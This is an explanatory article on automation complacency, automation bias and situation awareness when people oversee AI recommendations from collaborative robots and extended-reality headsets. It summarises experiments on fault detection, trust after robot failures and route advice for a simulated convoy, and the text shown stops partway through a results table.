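# Human Oversight of AI Recommendations in Collaborative Robotics and Extended Reality

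## Why people stop checking machine advice

In human oversight of AI recommendations, a machine recommends an action and a person decides whether to take it. In robotics the action is physical, such as an arm swinging or a vehicle turning, and it is often irreversible. Oversight protects people only to the extent that the person checks the recommendation before accepting it. Aviation researchers were writing about "complacent" pilots as early as 1981, and robotics researchers have since adopted much of their vocabulary.

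A worker might assemble gearboxes at a bench beside a robot arm, with no fence between them. The worker's headset draws a green outline around the next part and an arrow to where it belongs. The handle for steering the arm pushes back a little when the worker's hand strays from the path the computer has worked out. Occasionally, a line of text appears with a suggestion, such as a longer bolt or a different order of steps. The worker may follow each prompt or do something else.

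The arm is a *collaborative robot*, or *cobot*, designed to share a workspace with people without a fence. In *Human Factors Considerations and Metrics in Shared Space Human-Robot Collaboration*, a review of 61 experiments, Hopko, Wang and Mehta (2022) stress that the purpose of such machines is direct physical interaction. The headset is an *extended reality* (XR) display, which either replaces the user's view, as in virtual reality (VR), or adds graphics to it, as in augmented and mixed reality (AR and MR). The push in the handle is *haptic guidance*, which uses forces or vibrations, delivered through a control or something the operator wears, to push or cue the operator towards an action. Each of these prompts is an *AI recommendation*, which is any machine-generated proposal that the operator may accept, change or refuse, whether it comes as a picture, words or a force. An emergency stop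 is not a recommendation, because the operator cannot change or refuse it.

Several programs usually work together to produce such prompts. A vision model finds the parts in the camera image and estimates how they are positioned. A planner searches for an order of steps, or a path for the arm, that reaches the goal without hitting anything on its map. A language model can break an instruction such as "finish the left housing" into steps and state a reason for each. Zhang, Ma and Kragic (2025), in *Reframing Human–Robot Interaction Through Extended Reality*, describe how large general-purpose models are now being added to these systems, including vision-language models, which process images and text together. They cite work in which such models made robot control more flexible, and a VR system in which one reduced the time users needed for a task. They focus mainly on virtual robots that exist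 only inside the headset, but they list overtrust among the risks.

The parts of this chain fail in different ways. A vision model may mistake one bracket for another. A planner may compute a path that is correct for its map, but the map doesn't show a colleague who has just stepped in. A language model may fluently justify a step that damages the gearbox. The worker at the bench may see the same green outline in all three cases.

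### Complacency, bias and attention

*Automation complacency* is checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. Definitions vary, but Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, find three elements in most of them: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some norm requires, and performs worse as a result. The third element is a problem because a worker who never checks a robot arm would count as complacent only once the arm fails. Some researchers therefore compare how often people check with how often they should, whether or not an accident follows. This requires them to define the right rate, which is hard for a cobot because a missed error can lead to anything from a scratched part to a broken hand.

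*Automation bias* is the use of machine output in place of examining the evidence oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. A *commission error* is acting on a wrong recommendation, as when a headset outlines the wrong bracket and the worker installs it despite looking straight at it. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the machine gave no prompt, as when a worker lets a cracked bracket pass because the headset didn't flag it. Researchers also use the term *over-reliance* for accepting wrong recommendations and *under-reliance* for rejecting correct ones.

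A worker shows complacency when they are busy with the bolts and have not glanced at the robot arm for some minutes, and automation bias when they read a prompt and accept it without checking. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argued in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that these are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, and that attention is central to both. Psychologists had treated automation bias as a decision-making shortcut, like judging a product by its price, and Parasuraman and Manzey added that it depends on where people direct their attention.

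Parasuraman and Manzey's account is roughly that a person with several tasks cannot attend to all of them at once. The manual tasks need constant input, and neglect shows immediately. The automated task needs nothing until it fails, and each check that finds no fault makes the next seem less worthwhile, so attention drifts to the manual work. When the automation does fail, the person is looking elsewhere, or looks at the prompt without considering the evidence behind it. Parasuraman and Manzey thought this strategy could be rational where the automation is very reliable. A worker who looked up from tightening bolts every three seconds to watch a robot arm that errs once a month would do the job poorly.

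Eye-tracking studies fit this account. Merritt and colleagues cite several in which operators who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen where the failures appeared. They also cite failed attempts to fix the problem by moving the automated task to the middle of the screen. That result is relevant to headset design because headsets are good at placing graphics in the centre of the wearer's view.

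Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research up to 2010 and found that complacency and automation bias affected experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not remove complacency. Automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. If these findings hold for robots, a factory cannot solve the problem by putting its most experienced people on the line or by adding a second person to check.

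### The experiment behind the idea

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first measurements of how complacency affects performance. Across two experiments, 40 people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. An earlier report from the same group, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes the multi-task experiment in detail, with 24 adults aged 19 to 43.

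Each participant had three windows on the screen. They used a joystick in the first to keep a drifting target in the centre, and switched pumps on and off in the second to keep two fuel tanks at a set level. Software monitored the third, which showed four gauges with moving pointers. When a pointer shifted away from its normal position, the software usually lit a red warning and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key before the fault reset itself.

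Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For participants with constant, high reliability, the software caught 14 of them (87.5%) in each block, leaving two for the human. For those with constant, low reliability, it caught 9 (56.25%), leaving seven. For everyone else, reliability switched between these two levels every ten minutes. The experimenters told all participants that the gauges were automated and that they should concentrate on the tracking and the fuel. They also warned participants that the software was not completely reliable and that they were responsible for catching whatever it missed.

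The psychologist Ellen Langer used the idea of "premature cognitive commitment" to describe a fixed attitude that people form when they first meet a device. The attitude hardens each time the device behaves in the same way. This led to the prediction that people would become more complacent with automation that always behaved the same way than with automation that varied, even if neither was perfect.

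The results supported this. The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but in each of the next eleven blocks, participants using automation with variable reliability caught significantly more of the faults it missed. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's rate stayed low. For the last twenty minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off to simulate a catastrophic failure. The constant group improved when they had to find all sixteen faults themselves, but still did not reach the variable group's level.

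The team ruled out several simpler explanations. Both groups had detected faults well, and about equally, when they did the whole job by hand. Neither group traded speed for accuracy, and the variable group was more vigilant without doing worse at tracking or fuel management. The experimenters were surprised that, within the constant group, it made no significant difference whether the software caught 87.5% of the faults or 56.25%. But with 24 people spread over four arrangements, the study could easily have missed a modest difference, and Merritt and colleagues cite other studies in which higher reliability did go with more complacency. In practice, an operator who catches half of what the software misses would let through one fault every ten minutes with the more reliable software and three or four with the less reliable.

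The other experiment in the 1993 paper most strongly supports the attention account. When the gauges were the only task, people detected the failures very efficiently, and changes in reliability had no effect. So the constant group missed faults because other work competed for their attention, not because faults are hard to see or watching gauges is dull. The worker at the bench, with bolts in one hand and a handle in the other, nearly always has other work competing for attention.

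The result may not carry over fully to robots. Participants had ten minutes of manual practice, and a miss could not injure anyone. A person whose fingers are within a robot arm's reach may well look up more often. Participants were also told to concentrate on the other tasks, which must have drawn some attention away from the gauges. Everyone received this instruction, so it cannot explain the gap between the groups, but it may have made misses more frequent overall. On the other hand, the software in the experiment failed at least twice every ten minutes. Parasuraman's team expected complacency to limit performance after a total failure even when automation was right 99% of the time or more, and most products on sale aim for reliability closer to that level.

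The green light stayed on when the software missed a fault, so it gave false reassurance to any participant who glanced at it and skipped the pointers. Using machine output in place of the evidence in this way is automation bias, although the experiment is widely cited for complacency. Automation bias and complacency are hard to separate in practice.

### Situation awareness and how to measure it

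A person who stops looking loses *situation awareness*, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and projecting what will happen next. These three levels come from a model that the engineer Mica Endsley published in 1995, and Hopko and colleagues apply them to cobots. In their account, the operator perceives the robot's state and the available resources, understands what that state means for the goal, and predicts the robot's next state or its effect on the joint task.

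At the gearbox bench, the worker perceives that the arm is carrying a housing to the left. The worker then comprehends that it is heading for a fixture they have not yet cleared, and projects that in about two seconds it will press the housing down on a wrench and perhaps on the hand holding it. Complacency disrupts this process at the start, because a worker who does not look does not perceive the arm's movement. Automation bias probably disrupts it later, when the worker sees the bracket clearly but accepts the headset's information about what it is and where it goes.

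People judge their own situation awareness poorly because they cannot report what they do not know they have missed. Endsley's remedy is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Researchers use the operator's goals to work out what the operator needs to know. They then run a simulation of the task, freeze it without warning at a random moment, and ask questions such as where the arm is, what it is carrying and where it will be when the simulation resumes. They score the answers against the true state of the simulation and continue the task. According to *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)*, asking during the freeze avoids the problems of asking afterwards, when people have forgotten some things, reconstructed others and tend to over-generalise. The random timing keeps operators from preparing for the questions.

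The other experiment in the 1992 report shows why the timing matters. The software took over one task completely but had small lapses deliberately built in, and participants reported after a block which lapses they had noticed. They reported half of the lapses in the tracking task, 40% in the gauge task and a quarter in the fuel task. These figures don't distinguish lapses that participants missed from those they saw but forgot.

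In *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley presented two studies of whether SAGAT's interruptions change how people work, and concluded that the questions were not intrusive. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of fourteen earlier reviews, counts 38 tools, most with little evidence of validity. SAGAT has the most evidence, but also draws complaints that it is hard to use. A more serious limit is that it needs a simulation that can be frozen. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (2025), Festa, Kim and colleagues, including Endsley, give this as the reason for testing brain measurements that don't disturb the task, using electrical recordings from 29 people and optical ones from 24. On a working line, a supervisor could stop the cobot and question the worker, but stopping it would hint to the worker that there was something to notice.

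Good situation awareness does not guarantee a good decision. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate association between situation awareness and task performance. This is unsurprising because an operator can know exactly where a robot arm is going but lack the skill to redirect it, or judge the risk acceptable.

### Awareness of consequences

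Projection concerns what will happen next, but a person deciding whether to accept a recommendation needs to know specifically what will happen if they accept it. Here, *awareness of consequences* means knowing, before accepting a recommendation, what it will physically lead to, who could be harmed and who is accountable for it.

The phrase comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who used it for a different purpose, to study why people who hold the same moral norms do not all act on them. In *Awareness of Consequences and the Influence of Moral Norms on Interpersonal Behavior* (1968), Schwartz found that people's awareness of consequences correlated with how their peers rated their behaviour, but not with which norms they held. He concluded that awareness activates a norm and so lets it influence what a person does. A companion paper of the same year, *Words, deeds and the perception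 of consequences and responsibility*, also examined responsibility. The correlation between norms and behaviour was 0.02 among the people least likely to have their norms activated and 0.58 among those most likely to. The findings suggested that awareness of consequences and a sense of responsibility work together.

Schwartz, in *Normative influences on altruism*, later built this into a full model of helping behaviour, in which a felt moral obligation motivates people to help. *Explaining prosocial intentions* (2010) tested the causal links between the model's parts in a series of experiments, and added perceived control over the problem as a variable. Perceived control has a counterpart in robotics, where a worker who feels unable to change how the handle moves has less reason to ask what the movement will do.

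None of this research concerned robots. It was mostly about the harm that follows when people fail to help, whereas an operator has to consider the harm that may follow from following a machine's advice. Awareness of consequences is also not a standard measure in robotics. In the 61 experiments that Hopko and colleagues reviewed, the states researchers measured most often were trust (20 studies), mental workload (19) and anxiety (15).

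The physical part of awareness of consequences is still measurable in principle, because it is a conditional form of the projection level. A researcher could freeze a simulation after a prompt appears but before the operator answers, ask where the arm will go if the operator accepts and who is within its reach, and check the answers against the simulation. The researcher couldn't check answers about who is responsible this way, because responsibility depends on the law and workplace rules, and workers and managers may honestly disagree about it. An operator can also do well on one part and badly on the other, for example by predicting the arm's path accurately but assuming that the manufacturer is responsible for whatever it hits.

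### Counting the errors

For tasks in which the operator either accepts or rejects each piece of advice, a short formula connects the quality of the advice and the behaviour of the person with the result:

team error = P(advice wrong) × P(accept if wrong) + P(advice right) × P(reject if right)

P stands for probability. The first product is the share of cases lost to over-reliance, and the second is the share lost to under-reliance.

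| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | Right action | Error (under-reliance) |
| Advice wrong | Error (over-reliance) | Right action, by assumption |

Suppose the headset is wrong in 10% of cases, and the worker accepts 40% of the wrong prompts and rejects 5% of the right ones. The team error is 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.085, or 8.5%. A worker who accepted everything would be wrong 10% of the time, so the checking has helped, though not by much. Now let the headset improve until it is wrong in only 1% of cases, and leave the worker's habits as they were. The team error falls to about 5.4%, but blind acceptance would now give 1%. The worker has become the main source of error. In general, checking beats blind acceptance only when

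P(advice wrong) × P(reject if wrong) > P(advice right) × P(reject if right)

and the better the advice, the fewer needless rejections this leaves room for. At 1% wrong advice the worker in the example could afford to reject only about 0.6% of the right prompts.

That conclusion assumes that all errors are equally harmful, which is seldom true in robotics. Rejecting a good prompt may waste a few seconds, whereas following a bad one may result in the loss of a finger. Anyone who applies the formula to a dangerous task should multiply each term by the harm that the error would cause. Checking may then be worthwhile even when the advice is very good.

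The formula also assumes that an operator who rejects wrong advice then does the right thing. This is true by definition when there are only two options, but often false when there are many. A worker who notices that the outlined bracket is wrong may not know which of the other five is right. If the worker in the first example finds the right action after only 70% of the rejected wrong prompts, another 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.30 = 1.8% of cases go wrong, and the total rises to 10.3%, slightly worse than accepting everything. The formula can also overstate errors when the advice is good, because a worker who rejects a sound order of steps may choose another that is just as sound.

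Designers want operators to have *calibrated trust*, which rises and falls with how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. A questionnaire measures only an overall level of trust, and the overall acceptance rate is also too coarse. Consider two workers whose headsets are right 90% of the time. One accepts 90% of the right prompts and 10% of the wrong ones. The other cannot tell right prompts from wrong ones and accepts 82% of each. Both accept 82% of all prompts and might give the same answer on a trust scale, but the first has a team error of 10% and the second has one of 24.4%. To detect this difference, a researcher has to know which prompts were wrong and count the responses to those separately. One such measure is how often surgeons accept wrong AI overlays.

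What people say about their trust in a system may not predict how much they use it. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) put 17 US military aviators through four trials of a multi-task simulation that included tracking and managing resources, with automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. The aviators filled in one questionnaire on their general readiness to trust technology and another, after each trial, on their trust in this automation. The general scores predicted the specific ones, but neither predicted the aviators' behaviour in switching the automation on, following its prompts or leaving it running. The aviators were more likely to do what a prompt proposed when their workload was heavier.

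Seventeen people are too few to show that trust has no influence, and Merritt and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who trusted a system more monitored it less well. They add that a heavy workload can draw attention away from monitoring even when trust is low, which a trust scale would not detect. Trust scores are even harder to interpret for cobots. According to Hopko and colleagues, trust in a robot that shares one's workspace has more to do with safety than trust in automation generally does, so a low score may mean that the worker doubts the advice or only that the worker is afraid of the robot arm.

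## Cobots on the factory line

A cobot on an assembly line often recommends a part by taking it from the store and setting it down in front of the worker, who accepts the recommendation by fitting it. For *Operators and their human–robot interdependencies*, Wolffgramm, Corporaal and Groen (2025) built a small keyboard workshop in a laboratory. They mainly studied *job decision latitude*, the freedom workers have to decide how they do their work. Engineers usually fix in advance what a cobot does and how fast it moves, and the team wanted to see what would happen if operators could change this. They also tested whether people noticed when the cobot brought the wrong part.

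The 40 participants were Dutch students with an average age of 21. Most were on technical courses, and few had recent experience with cobots. A researcher playing the foreman told them they worked for a company making small batches of custom keyboards. Each participant built five keyboards by hand, fitting 40 keys to each, and after a break built the same five with a cobot. Each keyboard had to be finished without errors within seven and a half minutes. The cobot could do four jobs: fetch the empty keyboard, check its barcode, collect the keys and lay them out in order, and inspect the finished product.

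A card draw divided the participants into three groups. Fifteen could only pause the cobot. Thirteen could also change its speed and take over any of its four jobs. The other twelve could do all of this and also edit the cobot's programs.

To test for complacency, the researchers altered one program so that the cobot also collected three faulty keys. Each operator faced three such checks and passed a check by leaving the faulty keys in their sockets. The researchers counted an operator as complacent after two failed checks. They also tested situation awareness during the work with questions modelled on SAGAT.

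| Results with the cobot | Pause only | Pause, speed and jobs | All of these and programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboards built faster than by hand | 16 of 75 | 28 of 64 | 21 of 59 |
| Change in the number of keyboards on time and free of errors | +7% | 0% | −9% |
| Operators who passed all three levels of situation awareness | 9 of 15 | 5 of 13 | 8 of 12 |
| Operators who passed most faulty-key checks | 6 of 15 | 4 of 11 | 8 of 11 |

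Wolffgramm and colleagues conclude that productivity improved strongly when operators had more freedom, but every group built fewer than half of its keyboards faster with the cobot than by hand. Participants always did the manual session first, so they had practiced on five keyboards, and were perhaps tired, before they started with the cobot. In the pause-only group, the average time by hand fell from 449 seconds for the first keyboard to 327 for the fifth. The comparison with manual work therefore mixes the effect of the cobot with the effect of the session order.

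The faulty-key results matter more for oversight. Most operators took keys they should have left alone, both in the pause-only group and in the group that could change the speed and the jobs. Wolffgramm and colleagues explain the two groups' failures in opposite ways. In their account, the pause-only group had a slow cobot that otherwise worked flawlessly, so people followed its output and thought about other things. In the other group, twelve of the thirteen operators turned up the speed and then struggled to keep pace. Both explanations fit Parasuraman and Manzey's account of attention, but Wolffgramm's team proposed them after seeing the results, and the experiment can't show that either is right.

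The operators who could edit programs did much better, with eight of eleven passing most checks. The researchers suggest that working on the programs kept them alert. However, half of this group changed at least one program, and some of the changes removed the faulty-key routine. After that, the cobot brought no faulty keys, and the operator could pass without looking. Removing the routine may have been the best oversight in the experiment, since it corrected the fault at its source, but it means the score can't measure how closely people watched. The samples are also small. Pooling the two groups that could not edit programs gives 10 passes out of 26, and an exact test comparing that with 8 out of 11 gives a p-value of about 0.08.

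Two operators rewrote programs without help, and the cobot then left out keys or stopped in unexpected places. Six others did not edit the programs because they felt short of time.

Pausing the cobot was the only control that every operator had, and they rarely used it. Only three people in the pause-only group did so, once or twice each, to inspect their own work, verify the cobot's output or catch up. Ten of the group's fifteen members said afterwards that having only this option was very limiting. A third of the group also failed the questions about what was happening around them, which matters because a stop button only protects people if the operator notices a reason to press it. The failures surprised the researchers because the slow cobot had left plenty of time to look.

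The researchers planted no faulty keys in the manual session, so it isn't possible to compare how many the same people would miss with and without a cobot. An earlier experiment with circuit boards does include such a comparison.

### What people report and what they miss

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to look for cracks, scratches and bad soldering in 320 images of circuit boards. Half worked alone. The others received boards they believed a robot arm had already inspected, with red marks around the defects. The images were blurred except for a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board participants looked at and for how long.

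The robot marked every defect in the first three quarters of the task but left five unmarked in the last quarter. People working after the robot found 3.3 of these five on average, while people working alone found 4.2. Both groups uncovered almost the whole surface of the boards and rated their own effort as high. Cymek and colleagues suspect that people working after the robot kept moving the mouse but paid less attention to what it uncovered.

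Practice or expectations may explain some of the gap. By the last quarter, people working alone had spent three blocks finding defects themselves, while the others had seen only defects that were already marked and may have expected unmarked ones to be very rare. Either way, a supervisor could not have learned about the missed defects by asking these participants whether they had checked the boards carefully.

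Questionnaires are often the only practical instrument in a working factory. *The Relationships of Human-Cobot Interaction Fluency with Job Performance and Job Satisfaction* surveyed 200 professional cobot operators online, aged 23 to 55, who had worked with robots for just over six years on average. Surveys like this reach people whom laboratory studies usually miss. The systematic review *Understanding Workers’ Well-Being and Cognitive Load in Human-Cobot Collaboration* covered 46 studies, most of which took place in laboratories without real shop-floor workers. The reviewers point out that factories add shift patterns, production pressure, relationships with managers and differences in skill, which could all affect how people work with cobots.

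A questionnaire can show whether operators feel rushed, bored or unable to influence the cobot, and whether those feelings accompany low satisfaction. Researchers can also use it to compare shifts or follow the same people over months. It cannot count the wrong parts that operators fitted without noticing. Operators' answers about checking may depend on who will read them, because they could lose their jobs for admitting they didn't look.

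To count missed errors, researchers can plant faults, as Wolffgramm and colleagues did, or have someone inspect the products again. Planting faults on a live line requires a second inspection anyway, to keep the faulty products from customers. Planted faults may also differ from natural ones. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026), a report on a cobot that looks for defects on a kitchen-appliance line in Turkey, lists changing light and badly synchronised sensors among the problems that laboratory work neglects. Poor light could make such a system fail many times in one afternoon and then hardly at all for a week, which is harder to watch for than three faulty keys at regular intervals.

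### A scale for the tendency to complacency

Some researchers have tried to identify in advance who is likely to stop checking automated systems. They call this general tendency *complacency potential*. The original scale for measuring it dates from 1993 and has questions about technologies such as cash machines and video recorders. According to *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a guide to such scales, it measures the attitudes people hold before they use a system, not the trust they learn from using it.

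Merritt and colleagues wrote ten new items that name no particular technology and mostly describe busy situations. They recruited 500 people through an online marketplace for small paid tasks and kept the answers of 475. They ran a factor analysis on a random half of the sample to group items that people tended to answer alike, then tested the resulting structure on the other half, where it fitted adequately.

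The items formed two groups. *Alleviating Workload* covers using automation to reduce one's work, with items such as "Automation should be used to ease people's workload." *Monitoring* covers whether automation needs watching once it is running, and a typical item is "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time." The two factors correlated at only 0.21, so Merritt and colleagues recommend treating them as separate scales. A worker may want a cobot to do the heavy lifting and still believe in watching it closely.

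To validate the scales, the researchers asked the same people to imagine being very busy and to say how often they would monitor automation in five situations, including riding in a self-driving car and using the autopilot of a full passenger jet. People with higher Monitoring scores, who saw less need to watch automation, said they would monitor it less (r = −0.38). This link remained after the researchers controlled for the older scale, general trust in machines, expectations of automation and liking for multitasking. The answers were almost unrelated to scores on Alleviating Workload (r = −0.07) and the older scale (r = −0.08).

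A correlation of −0.38 is of limited use for choosing staff. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 62% of the workers in the top half for Monitoring scores would also be in the half that intended to monitor less, compared with 50% by chance. The survey also recorded only what people said they would do, just after they had reported their attitudes. Merritt and colleagues recommend testing the scale against actual behaviour, for example with eye tracking. They also note that most respondents knew only everyday automation such as car navigation, and that professionals in dangerous jobs may answer differently.

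A tendency to complacency is also different from an observed failure to monitor. Someone who scores high on the scale may still watch a cobot closely because it moves near their hands, while a low scorer may miss a faulty key because the line is running too fast. The scale could help explain why two workers at the same bench behave differently, but it can't show that either has stopped checking.

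### Trust after a failure

An operator who sees a cobot fail has a reason to watch it more closely. Much of the research on such failures is about how to win back the operator's trust. In *Trust and Human Autonomy after Cobot Failures*, Glawe, Kremer and colleagues (2025) put 39 people in a virtual warehouse, where they pulled a red lever to make a cobot fetch a package from a shelf. The participants' average age was 26, and only three worked in production.

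Each participant did six tasks in random order. The cobot delivered the package in two of them and failed in the other four, either mildly (its gripper didn't work) or severely (it hit another shelf and knocked it over). After only half of the failures, a screen beside the cobot displayed information about the fault and the next steps. Whenever the cobot failed, participants had to climb a staircase and fetch the package themselves. After every task, they rated from 1 to 6 their trust in the cobot and how far the task had satisfied their need for autonomy, meaning the sense of acting by their own choice.

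Trust averaged 4.04 after the successful tasks and 2.71 after the failures. The effect size (Cohen's d) was 1.53, meaning the average drop was about one and a half times the typical variation in the drop between participants. Autonomy fell from 4.34 to 3.55 (d = 0.89). Severe failures reduced trust more than mild ones, with a partial eta squared of 0.199, meaning severity accounted for about 20% of the variation in trust ratings after setting aside the other effects in the design. Severity had no significant effect on autonomy, perhaps because participants had to climb the same stairs in either case.

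The on-screen information raised ratings of both trust (partial eta squared = 0.143) and autonomy (0.145). These effects are large by the usual conventions, but the ratings recovered only modestly. Average trust was 2.57 after failures without information and about 2.85 after failures with it. The information restored roughly a fifth of the trust and a quarter of the autonomy lost relative to the successful tasks. The standardised effects look large because each participant was compared with themselves, so even a small shift stands out if most people share it.

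In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) studied repeated failures by a real robot. Fifty-four people, mostly students and university staff, each solved six tangram puzzles with a one-armed robot. In each puzzle, the robot placed four of the seven pieces and the participant placed three. The researchers made the robot fail in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. It froze for 15 seconds, put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged, or failed to close its gripper and carried on as if it were holding a piece. Eighteen participants saw the same kind of failure three times, and 36 saw each kind once.

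The researchers also varied the robot's scripted response to its own failure, which they called its level of awareness. With no awareness, the robot continued in silence. With partial awareness, it played a message that said something might have gone wrong, apologised, and asked for any problem to be fixed. With full awareness, it named the fault, apologised, and then corrected a misplaced or dropped piece itself. Every participant experienced all three responses.

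Participants rated trust on a seven-point scale and the robot's apparent intelligence on a five-point scale. Average trust fell from 6.66 after the first puzzle to 5.69 after the first failure. According to the abstract, repeating the same failure lowered both ratings less than mixing failures did, but the detailed results are weaker. Whether failures were repeated or mixed made no significant difference to trust (χ² = 0.85, p = 0.36). Intelligence ratings differed between the two groups only after the second failure, and only just (z = −1.97), and the difference was gone by the third.

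The robot's response mattered more. After a misplaced piece or a failed grip, participants trusted the robot more if it gave a message than if it stayed silent (|z| between 3.6 and 6.4). When the robot froze, a message made no significant difference. Tabatabaei and colleagues report no standardised effect sizes. Their χ² and z values indicate how strong the evidence for a difference is, not how large the difference would be in practice.

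Severity affected trust here too. Participants considered freezing the least severe failure, and they trusted the robot less after the other two. The severity of the previous failure also affected trust. Tabatabaei and colleagues say that a severe failure reduces trust more when it follows a mild one, but the test of that combination was not significant (p = 0.19).

The interviews provide some of the most useful evidence for oversight. One participant recalled that when the robot silently put a piece in the wrong place, "it made me believe I was analysing the puzzle wrong." Another did not know what to do next. The first participant saw the error but doubted their own judgement, which is how automation bias might start in someone who is paying full attention. A message about a possible robot fault could help such a person trust their own judgement, and this may be a better argument for the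 messages than the trust ratings.

### Does restored trust help people catch errors?

Both experiments treat lost trust as damage to be repaired, but in the warehouse the cobot failed in four of six tasks, and participants who trusted it less at the end than at the start were being reasonable. The on-screen information did not make the cobot more reliable. If it made clear that the cobot had stopped, it may have given people good reason to feel safer, but not to expect the next package to arrive.

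*Advanced Robotics and Automation*, a 2022 policy brief for the European Union's workplace-safety agency, EU-OSHA, argues for calibrated trust. It warns that people who trust a robot too much neglect their duty of care and miss defects, which can damage the product or injure someone. Workers who trust it too little may stop using it, or watch it so closely that they neglect other tasks. The brief recommends being open about a robot's capabilities without giving workers more information than they can process. It also recommends leaving off features such as eyes and ears unless the robot can see or hear, because they lead people to expect abilities it lacks.

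The brief argues that operators who trust a robot follow its suggestions and accept its information, and can therefore make informed decisions. That does not follow, because an operator can accept a suggestion without knowing how good it is. The brief also acknowledges that the research it reviewed offered no concrete strategies against automation bias beyond encouraging training.

The formula for team error shows how repairing trust can both help and harm. Suppose a cobot brings the right key 90% of the time. After a failure, a wary worker rejects 90% of the wrong keys but also 20% of the right ones, for a team error of 19%. An apology puts the worker at ease, and they now reject only 60% of the wrong keys and 5% of the right ones. The team error falls to 8.5%, but the worker fits a wrong key in 4% of all cases, up from 1%. The apology has made things worse overall if fitting a wrong key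 does more than 4.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

An explanation could avoid this trade-off by helping the worker tell good deliveries from bad ones. A worker who learns that the gripper did not close properly can check it next time. In the tangram experiment, only the full response named the fault, but participants' trust was not significantly higher after it than after the vague apology. With 54 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but the result suggests that trust ratings are a poor guide to how much useful information a message contains.

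The ratings also don't show what people would do next, because trust and reliance are not linearly related, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), a review of this research. Cobot studies cited by Hopko and colleagues also link higher trust to weaker monitoring, which is a reason to worry about messages that raise trust on their own. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) describes an experiment that came closer to measuring behaviour. Participants were willing to let a robot try again in 90% of cases after one failure but only 63% after two, even though it had apologised. The robot's expressions improved how people felt about the interaction more than they restored belief in its reliability. That pattern is fairly healthy, but willingness to let a robot try again doesn't show whether anyone watches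 the next attempt.

Neither Glawe and colleagues nor Tabatabaei and colleagues measured whether people caught more errors. In the warehouse experiment, nobody could overlook a falling shelf or a package that never came. A small change to that experiment would measure error detection. The packages carried pictures of tools, so after some of the failures the cobot could deliver a package with a similar but wrong picture. The researchers could then count how many people put it on the table, with and without the earlier message on the screen.

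## Route advice for a robot convoy, with and without reasons

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes two experiments for the US Army Research Laboratory. Researchers counted how many wrong proposals people accepted from a software agent, which gave its reasons to some participants and not to others. Each participant sat at a desktop computer and supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles: their own crewed vehicle, a ground robot and a drone. The agent, RoboLeader, planned the route and proposed a detour when the convoy approached a possible hazard. The participant then either accepted the detour or kept to the original road.

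Each participant completed three missions of about half an hour. RoboLeader made six proposals per mission, two of them wrong, so it was right 12 times out of 18. Participants could use a commander's text messages to work out which proposals were wrong. An icon on the map might mark a possible roadside bomb, and the commander might then confirm the threat or report that the road was clear again. If the road was clear, the participant was supposed to reject the detour. Everyone received enough information to route the convoy correctly without RoboLeader's help.

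Participants also had to watch the vehicles' camera feeds and click on hostile figures, who appeared among civilians and friendly soldiers. Messages arrived about every 30 seconds, and some were meant for other units. The commander also asked 18 questions per mission to test situation awareness, without pausing the simulation as SAGAT does. When RoboLeader proposed a detour, participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge it, and the simulation then paused until they decided. The other tasks could therefore distract participants from the commander's messages, but not from the final decision about the detour.

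Sixty people, with an average age of 21, completed each experiment. The researchers recruited them through the University of Central Florida. They trained for about an hour and a half and had to score 90% on a test before starting. Five others had to leave because they fell asleep during their sessions, so the simulation may have been tedious in some of the ways real supervision is.

The researchers divided each sample into three groups of 20. The no-reasons group saw only that RoboLeader recommended a new route. The reasons group also saw the reason, such as a potential roadside bomb. The report-age group saw the reason and how many hours earlier RoboLeader had received the information.

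### Scoring complacency

Wright and colleagues counted how many wrong proposals each participant accepted, from 0 to 6, as a sign of complacency. Accepting a wrong proposal is a commission error, so this score measures automation bias more directly than it measures a failure to monitor. The researchers also counted how many of the 12 right proposals each participant rejected, as a sign of distrust or poor situation awareness.

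People also accept wrong proposals through honest mistakes. To distinguish these from complacency, the researchers timed each decision, reasoning that complacent people deliberate less and answer sooner. But they also treated quick decisions as a sign of good performance. A participant may answer quickly because they have stopped checking, or because they read the commander's message a minute ago and already know the answer. Eye tracking could have helped to settle this by showing whether participants had read the messages, but the researchers used it to estimate workload instead.

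### When the map showed one route

In the first experiment, the map showed hazards only on the original road. The researchers told participants nothing about the detour except that it was at least as safe.

| First experiment (averages) | No reasons | Reasons | Reasons and report age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals accepted, of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right proposals rejected, of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
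| Correct decisions, of 18 | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| Seconds per decision | 7.6 | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| Mental demand | 74.8 | 79.8 | 72.5 |
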